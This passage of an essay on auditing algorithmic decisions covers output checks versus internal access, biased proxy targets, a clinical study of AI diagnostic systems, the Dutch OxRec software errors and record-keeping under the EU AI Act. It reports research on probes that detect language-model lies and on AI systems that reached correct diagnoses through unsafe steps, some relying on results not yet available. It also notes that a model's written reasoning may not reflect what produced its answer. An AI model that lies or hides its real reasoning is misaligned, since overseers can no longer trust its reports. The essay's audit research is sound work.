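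Companies object that giving auditors access to more than a system's outputs would expose trade secrets. Google claimed while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They propose letting auditors run their analyses through a remote interface without receiving a copy of the model, or work in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors.

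Their paper surveys techniques, most of them for large neural networks, and does not measure how much each level of access improves an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did measure this, in an experiment published in November 2026. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that they trained to carry out an audit task. They then varied three resources together:

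- **Access** began with the audited model's output alone. The next levels added the numerical score or probabilities behind the output, and then one internal layer after another.
- **Data** was the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks. In the first, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. In the second, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible, and the probe had to detect this manipulation. In the third, it had to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie.

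The researchers scored the first task by the average error of the estimate and the other two by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer or lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
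| Manipulated evidence | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | 4 language models | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first internal layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with the most data |

Data and compute mattered most for estimating the fairness gap. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and averaging over more outputs makes the estimate more precise. With 100 queries and a large probe, the outputs alone gave an accurate estimate.

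Whether a probe could detect manipulated evidence depended on what it could access. A probe that received only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. A plausible answer doesn't reveal that it belongs to a different input, but the model's internal layers keep some trace of the input they processed.

In the third task, training data and access to internal layers could partly substitute for each other. A probe trained on 3,000 exchanges with no internal layers scored 0.90 on average, and one trained on 100 exchanges with a single internal layer scored 0.92. A probe with 3,000 exchanges and one internal layer scored 0.98. But these probes did much worse on kinds of lies not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies, more access or more data lowered the score.

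The small classifiers had five inputs each and worked on synthetic data, so the figures won't carry over directly to a benefits system. A better method might achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also did not test access to documentation or logs, which would have revealed the misread income field.

Even so, the experiment shows that "black-box access is insufficient" is too general. The claim holds for an auditor who has to detect cheating, but it is much weaker for one who has genuine outputs and wants to know how far results differ between groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Cen also co-wrote, describes the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. The manipulation task shows that this guarantee fails when the developer controls the answers. A fairness gap calculated from substituted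 answers would be worthless, however precise, because it would not describe the system being audited.

An auditor can sometimes avoid this problem by collecting results from the people who received them. If the auditor of Pereira's city gathers decision letters from claimants, the city cannot swap them.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

An output check also depends on what the auditor compares the outputs with. US health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex health needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software predicted patients' costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised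 the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both figures to the dollar will rank the second patient lower, and since these programmes have limited places, that patient may miss out. An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs would find no fault. Splitting the results by race would not have helped either, because the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes.

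Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. This was also a check of outputs against outcomes, but it used the outcome the programme was meant to address. The study is therefore evidence against careless output checks, not all output checks. An auditor who had read only the vendor's procedures could easily have missed the bias.

The finding is now seven years old and comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers later developed a corrected version that was much fairer and more accurate. Others have built tools to catch such mistakes early. One, AEquity, compares possible targets, such as total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, to find the one that introduces the least bias. Such a tool can only compare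 targets that somebody has thought to measure. AEquity's developers tested it on this case with records from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the original software as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its target may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who selected the target, what alternatives they considered and why the measure represents the real goal. Pereira's city would have to explain why its model predicts mismatches of any kind when the stated purpose is to catch dishonest claims, an explanation that no set of scores can provide.

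Auditors who agree on the target can still disagree about the standard. When journalists found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, its developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing tool confirmed both claims from the same data. The dispute was about what counts as fair, so more cases would not have settled it.

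### Correct diagnoses reached by unsafe steps

Output checks on medical diagnostic systems usually test whether the final diagnosis is correct. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what this check misses. The study used 300 cases: 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cardiology admissions from the US database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the public benchmark ASCENT.

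The researchers replayed each case as a series of checkpoints. The first was admission, and hospital cases had another on each later day that brought new results. At every checkpoint, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, never the doctors' opinions or plans. It had to propose diagnoses, tests and treatment, and say whether to keep the patient in hospital. The researchers tested seven systems on the Chinese cases and four on each of the other two sets. The US database's terms prohibit sharing its records with commercial AI services, so for those cases the researchers used only systems they could run themselves.

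Each decision received two ratings. Clinical validity was scored 2 (acceptable), 1 (suboptimal but defensible) or 0 (unacceptable). Potential harm was scored from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and the researchers counted a decision as potentially unsafe if it scored 2 or higher. They kept the ratings separate because an unjustified test may do no harm and a defensible treatment may carry real risk.

A language model rated every decision. People with clinical backgrounds then rated a sample of 300 trajectories, each containing all of one system's decisions on one case. Three people from a pool of ten scored each of the 1,372 decisions in the sample. The median was normally the final score, but a senior physician decided when the scores were far apart. The researchers calculated the main results from these human ratings, weighted to represent all the trajectories. The language model had rated 50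 per cent of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 per cent by the clinicians' standard.

In the Chinese hospital cases, 78.6 per cent of trajectories ended in an acceptable diagnosis. Of these, 55.2 per cent included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm (95 per cent interval 42.9 to 66.9), and 24.8 per cent included at least one unacceptable decision. The corresponding figures were 76.2 and 51.0 per cent for the US cases, and 39.6 and 24.3 per cent for the teaching cases.

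The most common fault in the hospital cases was leaving out something urgent (42 per cent of faults), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15 per cent). The rate of unsafe decisions rose from 23 per cent at admission to 29 per cent at the last checkpoint before discharge.

The 55.2 per cent is an average over good and bad systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6 per cent of its hospital trajectories, but 35.2 per cent of those included a potentially unsafe decision. The systems also ranked differently on diagnosis than on safety. Google's Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but more of those trajectories included a potentially unsafe decision, so a hospital choosing between the two on diagnostic accuracy would have picked the less safe one.

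A trajectory with more decisions also has more chances to include a bad one. But in 40.5 per cent of the hospital trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis, a potentially unsafe decision had already occurred at one of the first two checkpoints, which include admission.

In a separate test on the hospital cases, the researchers gave five systems the whole record from the start and asked what they would have decided at each checkpoint. The final diagnosis was acceptable in 77.8 per cent of trajectories, compared with 77.4 per cent before, so checking only final diagnoses would have shown almost no difference. But the share of trajectories with an unacceptable decision along the way, as rated by the language model, rose from 55.3 to 88.7 per cent. In about half of the decisions, the systems openly relied on results that did not exist yet at that checkpoint.

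Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone corrects a system. They stopped trajectories at the first serious error and continued each one from that point with different kinds of feedback. Clinicians rated 150 of these errors and their continuations without knowing which feedback the system had received.

| Feedback after the error | Error gone at the next checkpoint | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
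|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection without reasons | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Telling a system that its decision was rejected had almost no effect. Explaining the problem and the right action usually removed the error, but new problems followed more often. Only 39.6 per cent of the corrected cases ended with the error gone, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem. The corrections themselves seldom caused the new problems, since the clinicians thought that only 9 per cent of them introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new results had made it out of date. An auditor who checked only whether the original error had disappeared would have counted many cases as repaired even though they continued unsafely.

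One reason for caution is that the harm is potential, since no patient received care based on these decisions. Another is that the records are fixed. If a system requested a sensible test that the real doctors had not ordered, it got no result, and the patient in the record still received the real doctors' treatment whatever the system proposed.

Hindsight may have inflated the ratings. The raters knew the final diagnosis, and people who know how a case ended tend to judge earlier decisions more harshly. The researchers tried to limit this by showing raters only the evidence available at each checkpoint. They also instructed the language model not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it.

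The clinicians often disagreed about harm as well. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement among the three clinicians rating each decision was 0.23. In a pilot where all ten rated the same 50 errors, agreement was 0.16 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. In the correction study, the clinicians' standard confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 cases, but the benefit of a reasoned correction was just as clear in those 84. Three of the paper's authors served as the senior physicians who settled disagreements.

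Chen and colleagues report no ratings of the treating doctors' decisions on the same scale, which is the study's most important gap. Doctors also omit urgent tests and settle on diagnoses too early, and a strict reviewer who knew the outcome might find unsafe decisions in many of their cases. The study is therefore good evidence that these systems can reach a correct diagnosis through unsafe steps, but no evidence that they are more dangerous than doctors.

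The researchers checked outputs at every step instead of only at the end, without looking inside any model. They needed a dated record of what was known. For many audits, access to such outputs and records may be more useful than access to a model's weights.

### When results are enough

Defenders of output checks can argue that results matter most to the people affected. A tenant who loses her benefit still has to find the rent, even if the city followed its procedure. Good procedures can also produce bad results, which auditors can find only by checking the results. Medicine has long accepted treatments on evidence that they work, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

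Output checks are practical too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the least an auditor should have, because it gives concrete evidence about the system being audited. The same test works on any kind of model, and an auditor can easily repeat it or try new cases. The company also reveals less than it would by handing over its model. For outsiders such as journalists, an output check is often the only audit possible.

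These are strong arguments for always checking outputs. Whether an auditor can stop there depends mainly on how soon the correct decision becomes known, and for which people. Suppose a bank's software blocks a card payment as suspicious. The bank texts the customer, who confirms within minutes that the payment was genuine. If the software lets a fraudulent payment through, the customer will probably notice it on the next statement. The bank soon learns about both kinds of mistake from its customers, independently of the software. It also has thousands of cases a day and can usually undo the damage. If the error rate stays low for every group of customers, an auditor has little need to know how the software works.

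A lender, by contrast, sees outcomes only for the applicants it approves. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of those borrowers default. If 240 of the 300 rejected applicants would also have repaid, four out of five refusals were mistakes, but the lender's records would show only a 95 per cent repayment rate among approved borrowers. Even for approved loans, it may take years to learn whether borrowers repay, by which time the lender may have replaced the model. Vadlamani and colleagues list delayed or missing outcomes and changing data among the main obstacles to auditing systems in use. They propose continuous statistical monitoring instead of a single test, but monitoring cannot supply the missing outcomes either.

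Pereira's city has the same problem, because it mostly investigates claims that the software has flagged.

An output check can be enough when the standard is about results, it soon becomes clear whether accepted and rejected cases were decided correctly, and the sample is random and large enough to cover the groups that matter. The auditor must also know that the outputs are genuine, and mistakes must be correctable because the check comes after the decision. Decisions to approve or block card payments come close to meeting these conditions, but most decisions about benefits, loans and jobs do not. Even where the conditions hold, an output check cannot show why the bank blocked a particular customer's payment.

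### Unequal outcomes in US lending law

Comparing approval rates avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because a lender knows at once whom it has approved. If it approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants, an auditor can measure the difference from the decisions alone. That difference does not show whether the lender has broken the law, and in the United States the legal answer became less certain in 2026.

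The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the regulation that implements it, lenders could long be liable for disparate impact. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes this as liability for policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Liability did not require proof that the lender meant to discriminate. A gap in approval rates was not enough to establish liability, but it could lead to a case in which the lender had to justify its policy.

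The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, has removed this ground through *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The new text expressly states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

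It is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the Act, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations in Massachusetts asked a federal court to overturn the change. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The change leaves other statutes as they were. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

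For now, the federal regulator no longer treats unequal outcomes as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act unless someone intended them. An auditor can calculate the gap between 60 and 42 per cent, but the gap alone rarely shows intent. To establish intent, the auditor would have to use the lender's files to find out who chose the model's inputs, what they knew about the effects and which alternatives they rejected.

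## Inspecting the decision path: records, reconstruction and recalculation

An auditor can learn from a lender's files who chose a model's inputs only if the files exist and an outsider can trace the decision through them. A past decision is inspectable if an outsider can reconstruct it and test each of its steps. The auditor reconstructs the decision by establishing which data the system had, what it calculated and what people did with the result, and usually has to repeat a step to test it.

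An auditor can redo a calculation in two ways, which reveal different faults. The first is to replay it, which is possible only if the contractor kept a copy of the model. If the city's auditor runs Pereira's original data through the June version of the software and gets 82 again, this confirms that the record is complete and that nobody altered the score. But a replay repeats any mistake in the code. To find such a mistake, the auditor has to work out the result independently, from the benefit rules or the specification. Averaging Pereira's income over twelve months by hand gives €1,571, whereas the software used €2,900.

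### Lessons from administrative law and cryptography

Cobbe, Lee and Singh call their version of this idea reviewability. When English courts review an official's decision, they ask whether the official had the legal power to make it, considered the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones, followed a fair procedure and stayed within the bounds of reason. They do not normally ask whether the decision was the best one. Pereira's lawyer might argue that the caseworker misunderstood the income rule, or that the city let a score settle a question that the law leaves to an official. To support either argument, the lawyer would need documents from the time of the decision.

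The framework divides the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and calls for records from each stage. In Pereira's city, the commissioning records would include the city's reasons for scoring claims. The model-building records would show that the training cases came from investigators who had focused on people with irregular hours. Cobbe and her co-authors want information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the person who has to use it, such as a judge, who could do little with a gigabyte of server messages. They do not want organisations to record everything they can.

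Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues took a more technical approach in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and proposed that authorities prove "procedural regularity" instead. This means that the authority fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. A city could prove it as follows:

1. Before deciding any claims, the city computes a short code from its decision program and a secret random number, and publishes the code. The code reveals nothing about the program, but the city can't later substitute a different program that matches it. Cryptographers call this a commitment.
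2. For each claim, the city commits to the claimant's data and the result in the same way.
3. The city gives the claimant a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the committed program produces this result from this data. The claimant can check the proof without seeing the program.
4. If a court wants to examine the rule itself, the city hands over the program and the random number, and the court checks them against the published code.

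This would protect Pereira from a city that secretly made an exception for her or rewrote its rule after she complained. It also addresses the objection that inspection exposes trade secrets, since only the court sees the program. But the proofs require a lot of computation for large models, and they establish only that the city followed its program, so they would still succeed if the program misread the income field for everyone.

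### What a decision record must hold

A decision record is what an organisation stores about a single decision so that someone can reconstruct it later. The table lists what a full record would contain for a decision like Pereira's.

| Field | What to store | Use in Pereira's case |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Case number, date and time of each step | Shows that payment stopped before anyone had read the file |
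| Legal rule | The provision applied, in the version then in force | Shows that income meant a yearly average |
| Inputs | Each value as the system received it, with its source, date and definition | Shows €2,900 from the payroll register for June |
| Derived values | Every figure the software calculated from the inputs | Shows that the software treated €2,900 as regular income |
| System version | Exact versions of the model, code and settings, with stored copies | Allows a replay of the score |
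| Output | Score, category, warnings and error messages | Shows the 82 |
| Threshold | The cut-off in force, who set it and on what grounds | Leads to the manager who chose 70 |
| Display | What the caseworker saw on the screen | Shows a red flag without the underlying figures |
| Human action | Who decided, with what authority, their assessment before and after seeing the score, and their reasons | Shows that the caseworker misapplied the income rule |
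| Notice | The letter as sent | Shows that Pereira could not tell what to correct |
| Later events | Appeals, reruns, corrections and repayments | Shows whether the city fixed the income field |

Some of these fields are the same for thousands of decisions. The city can store the model and the reasons for the threshold once and put a reference in each record, as long as nobody overwrites the stored copy. Inputs are different because the payroll register changes. If the record only points to Pereira's current entry, an auditor who checks it in October will find her October income rather than the income used in the decision.

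Most software already keeps an activity log, but this is not enough for an audit, although organisations may assume it is. In Pereira's case, the log might show that a caseworker opened the file and the system displayed a score at 09:14, that the caseworker entered a refusal at 09:23 and that a letter went out at 09:25. An auditor could learn from this who handled the claim and that it took nine minutes. The log would be the same if Pereira had lied about her income, because it records events, not the grounds for the decision.

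An auditor must also be able to trust the record. If the department under audit can edit old entries, the auditor may be reading a version that someone altered to look better after the complaint. A common safeguard is a store where staff can add entries but not delete them, with a copy or cryptographic commitment held by another body.

### A public formula in faulty software

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend within one or two years. The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018 and came to use it about 44,000 times a year, according to *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), a press release from the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). A probation officer enters 13 characteristics, such as age, income, neighbourhood and drug use, and the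 software returns percentages and a category. For reoffending of any kind, a risk below 30 per cent counts as low, 30 to 50 per cent as medium and above 50 per cent as high. According to the government's Algorithm Register, the results go into a report for the client, the prosecutor and the judge.

Such a tool should be easy to audit. Researchers at Oxford derived the formula from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners and published all its numbers. Each characteristic raises or lowers a total, and a further calculation turns the total into a percentage. Yet the inspectors concluded in their full report, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, that the probation service had never applied the tool correctly. They found three defects in the software:

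- It used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round. This made prisoners look less likely to reoffend and everyone else more likely.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners.
- When calculating the risk of any reoffending, it added 0.512 for drug misuse instead of the published 0.571.

The second defect did no further harm because the first cancelled it out. The software wrongly classed short-term prisoners as non-prisoners, but because the formulas for the two groups were swapped, it still applied the correct one. Correcting only the swap would therefore have given short-term prisoners the wrong formula.

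The third defect seems tiny, but it could change a person's category. OxRec is a Cox model, a type of statistical model in which the total acts as an exponent. In the standard form of the model, the missing 0.059 raises the rate of reoffending by a factor of e^0.059, or about 1.06. If the faulty software gave a drug user a risk of 48.5 per cent, the correct figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.485)^1.06 ≈ 0.505

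or 50.5 per cent, so the report to the judge should have described the risk as high instead of medium.

The inspectors found the defects by checking the functional design, which describes what the software should do, and the source code, which determines what it does, against the published research. They also had the version history, a dated record of every change to the code, which showed that all three defects dated from 2018. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. An output check comparing predicted with actual reoffending might have shown that the estimates were too low for prisoners. But that error could as easily have come from the Swedish data, so the output check alone would not have identified a swap as the cause.

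### How often the category was wrong

To estimate the effect of the errors, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did.

| Category from the faulty software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
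| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For any reoffending, the risk category was wrong in about 21 per cent of combinations, and the correct category was usually higher. The software underestimated the risk in 75 per cent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and overestimated it in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. The two formulas differ less for violent reoffending, so the errors were smaller.

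These figures also include the effect of two characteristics that the service had left out. One was migration background, which it dropped because using it would have been discriminatory. The service gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the points for a migration background, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one, instead of refitting the formula without it. The other was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data did not include it, so the software treated everyone as free of it and underestimated the risk for people who were ill.

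The 21 per cent is a share of possible combinations, not of real people. A rare combination counts as much as a common one, so the share of actual reports with a wrong category could be higher or lower. The inspectors' own press release nevertheless refers to about a quarter of "the recommendations". The simulation does not support an estimate of about 9,000 wrong categories a year, which comes from multiplying 21 per cent by 44,000.

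The same problem affects the finding that most errors were underestimates. The tool has four categories for time spent in prison, and three of them are for six months or more. If every combination appears once, three quarters of the simulated people have spent at least six months in prison, and the swap reduced the estimated risk for this group. This may well be why 75 per cent of the errors were underestimates. The probation service also advises on many suspects who have not been convicted, and the swap raised the estimated risk for people outside prison. Overestimates could therefore be much more common among real clients than in the simulation.

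### Why publication protected nobody

The inspectors judged the service transparent about its use of the tool. The formula was public, every advisory report mentioned the score, and the inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published court rulings. But for seven years, nobody seems to have compared the formula with the software.

Before the launch, the developers tested the formula at the service's request on data from 15,401 people in the Netherlands. It separated reoffenders from others less well than in Sweden, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.75. It also overestimated reoffending overall, so the developers lowered everyone's estimate. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The service and the responsible minister defended it, but both sides were discussing the formula itself, which the service was not using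 correctly.

A similar dispute followed the inspectors' report. Seena Fazel, who led the research behind OxRec, rejects the claim that the tool "relies" on old Swedish data (NL Times, 2026), because his team had revised and adapted it for the Dutch population. The inspectors reply in effect that the adaptation shifted all the estimates together but left the weight of each characteristic unchanged from the Swedish original. They add that the Dutch version defines 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. For example, the original counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for children. Both sides can be right about the adaptation, but neither argument justifies the swapped formulas.

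The people closest to each case could not easily notice the error. Probation officers saw the result but not the weights, so they could not tell which characteristics had most affected it. A defence lawyer could have looked up the formula, but would also have needed the answers the officer had entered, the definitions behind them and a reason to suspect the arithmetic. The programmers had everything they needed to find the faults, but the service had too few software tests to catch them.

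Kroll and colleagues' proofs would have helped only if the service had committed to the published formula. The proofs would then have failed from the first case. If the service had committed to its own software instead, every proof would have succeeded, because the software applied the swapped formulas consistently.

### What remains unknown about OxRec

The inspectors did not study whether the errors changed officers' advice or judges' sentences. Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest probation organisation, thought it very unlikely that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the tool, but she could not rule it out (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). When a member of parliament asked whether anyone was known to have demonstrably received an unjustly heavy punishment because of an algorithm, the state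 secretary for justice, Claudia van Bruggen, answered no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). Her answer is weak evidence that there were no such cases, because the government also maintains that nobody can find out whether there were.

The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's formal response to the inspectors, gives the reason that probation advice always rests on human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. This is true of an officer's thoughts, but better records would have allowed a partial answer. The software displayed the score and then immediately asked for the officer's final assessment. If it had stored the officer's own estimate before displaying the score, an auditor could have looked for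 cases in which the officer moved towards a wrong score.

The scores may still be recoverable. The inspectors mention that the service could have retrained the tool on data collected since 2018. If those data include the officers' answers, someone could run the correct formula on the real cases and count how many categories change. The count would miss the effect of severe mental illness, which officers had no way to enter, but it would replace the 21 per cent with a figure based on actual people.

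The inspectors told the service's directors about their first findings in July 2025, and the service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, staff would have used it about 25,000 times in those seven months. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, defended the delay by saying that the pause affected many employees and required new working arrangements. The service had corrected the swap in the autumn of 2025. The ministry mentions a few other adjustments without listing them, so it is unclear whether OxRec applied the wrong formula to short-term prisoners between that repair and the pause.

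The service intends to bring the tool back after checking the whole software implementation. The ministry expected to update parliament in the autumn of 2026, but by early December there was no public confirmation that OxRec had returned. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry lists it as "In use", but the entry was last changed on 15 December 2025, two months before the pause.

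### Records for language models and agents

OxRec gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs. A language model may not, because it usually picks each word partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences in how shared computers carry out the arithmetic can change an answer. Suppose Pereira's city replaces its scoring software with a language model that reads each file and recommends a decision. An auditor would need several things that a record for OxRec does not include:

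- **The exact model version.** A provider may update a model without changing its name, or retire it altogether. The city may need a contract that preserves access to old versions.
- **All the instructions.** These include the standing instructions from the city or its contractor as well as the caseworker's question, along with settings such as the degree of randomness.
- **The documents.** Many systems first search a database and pass only the best matches to the model. The record should contain the passages that the model received and a list of those that the search found but left out.
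- **The original output.** Since a rerun may produce a different answer, the city has to store the first one, along with any changes the caseworker made to it.

Excluded documents matter because a model can reason well from an incomplete file. If Pereira's employer had sent the city a letter about the holiday allowance, but the search ranked it eleventh and gave the model only the first ten documents, the model's recommendation to refuse would look sensible to anyone who read only those ten.

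The auditor can test whether the missing letter mattered by running the case repeatedly. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 62 of 100 runs with the original ten documents, and in 9 of 100 when the auditor adds the letter. Comparing the two results shows that leaving out the letter made a large difference. Even without that comparison, the first result shows that Pereira's claim depended partly on chance. With 100 runs, the true refusal rate for the original documents could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 71 per cent. The auditor still needs the stored output to establish what the system did in June, because reruns show only what it tends to do with a file.

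An agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, needs a longer record. It might query the payroll register, calculate an average, write to the employer and stop a payment. For each of these tool calls, the record should contain the request, the response, the time and the permission under which the agent acted. If several agents work together, it should also contain the messages between them. The auditor can safely rerun the agent in an isolated copy of the system that supplies the recorded responses, whereas rerunning it on the live system might stop Pereira's payment a second time. This method works until the agent makes a new request, because the record contains no response to it.

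Many models also write out their reasoning. The city should keep this text, but it may not reflect what produced the answer.

Decision2Care, a clinical design from November 2026, records the evidence and the probabilities of the available options at each stage. In an invented case, a patient arrives with chest pain, and the record gives 60 per cent for observation, 25 per cent for an urgent heart examination and 15 per cent for discharge. An hour later a blood test comes back abnormal, and the probability for the urgent examination rises to 80 per cent. An auditor could see what evidence the system had at each point and whether the new result changed the probabilities. If the figure had stayed at 25 per cent, the auditor would know which step to investigate, even if the patient eventually got the right diagnosis.

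A dated record of this kind would also expose a system that used results not yet available at the time of the decision, as some did in Chen and colleagues' study. But the auditor has to establish whether a probability of 80 per cent is the chance that the examination is the best option or the chance that the model will recommend it. Doctors can test the first against outcomes in many patients, while the second describes only the model's behaviour.

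### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the organisation using the system monitor how it works. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

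The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a benefits or credit system, the provider has to work out which events to record. It could perhaps comply with a log that omits the threshold, the definition of income and the caseworker's reasons. Other parts of the Act require technical documentation, which would fill some of these gaps for the system as a whole but not for Pereira's claim.

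Six months is also short. Pereira's appeal could easily take longer, and the errors in OxRec went unnoticed for seven years. A city that deletes its logs after six months could meet the minimum and still be unable to explain a decision challenged in court.

Under the Act's postponed timetable, the logging duties start in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities get more time to bring their existing systems into compliance, but no permanent exemption. For OxRec, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gives the deadline for most requirements as 2 August 2030, twelve years after the tool was introduced.

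The probation service had taken no steps to comply with the Act because it did not consider OxRec, which does not keep learning while in use, to be AI. The inspectors replied that the Act does not require an AI system to keep learning. They accepted that three other tools, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, fall outside the Act because people devised the scoring rules. An auditor would still need much the same records for these tools. The manuals require a combined score when officers use more than one of them, but the software does not calculate it, so officers may combine the results incorrectly.

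### Privacy, cost and unread records

Full records also create risks. A file on Pereira's income and working hours, or on a suspect's addiction, can leak or be read by staff who don't need it for their work. EU data protection law also prohibits organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need to. But an organisation that has used such data to refuse a benefit needs them for as long as the person can challenge the refusal. It can restrict access, log who opens a record, and delete the personal details once the periods for appeal and audit have passed, while keeping the model and the code.

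Collecting less data can also make it harder to protect people. The probation service removed migration background from OxRec to avoid discrimination. Checking whether the neighbourhood score acts as a proxy for it requires knowing the migration background of at least a sample of clients. A separate research file, which officers cannot see and the software does not use, could hold this information with less risk than a new field in every record.

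Storage costs little for a tool like OxRec. If each record takes up two kilobytes, 44,000 records a year come to 88 megabytes. Even for a language model that reads a megabyte of documents per case, storing those documents would take only 44 gigabytes a year. The larger expense is staff time for designing the records, keeping old versions working and answering requests. It makes sense to spend more of that time on advice to a criminal court than on a blocked card payment that the bank can release within minutes.

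The most serious objection is that organisations will keep excellent records that nobody reads, the kind of ritual Power described. The OxRec case supports this objection, since the formula, the code and the version history were available for years. More documents would not have helped unless it was someone's job to compare them.

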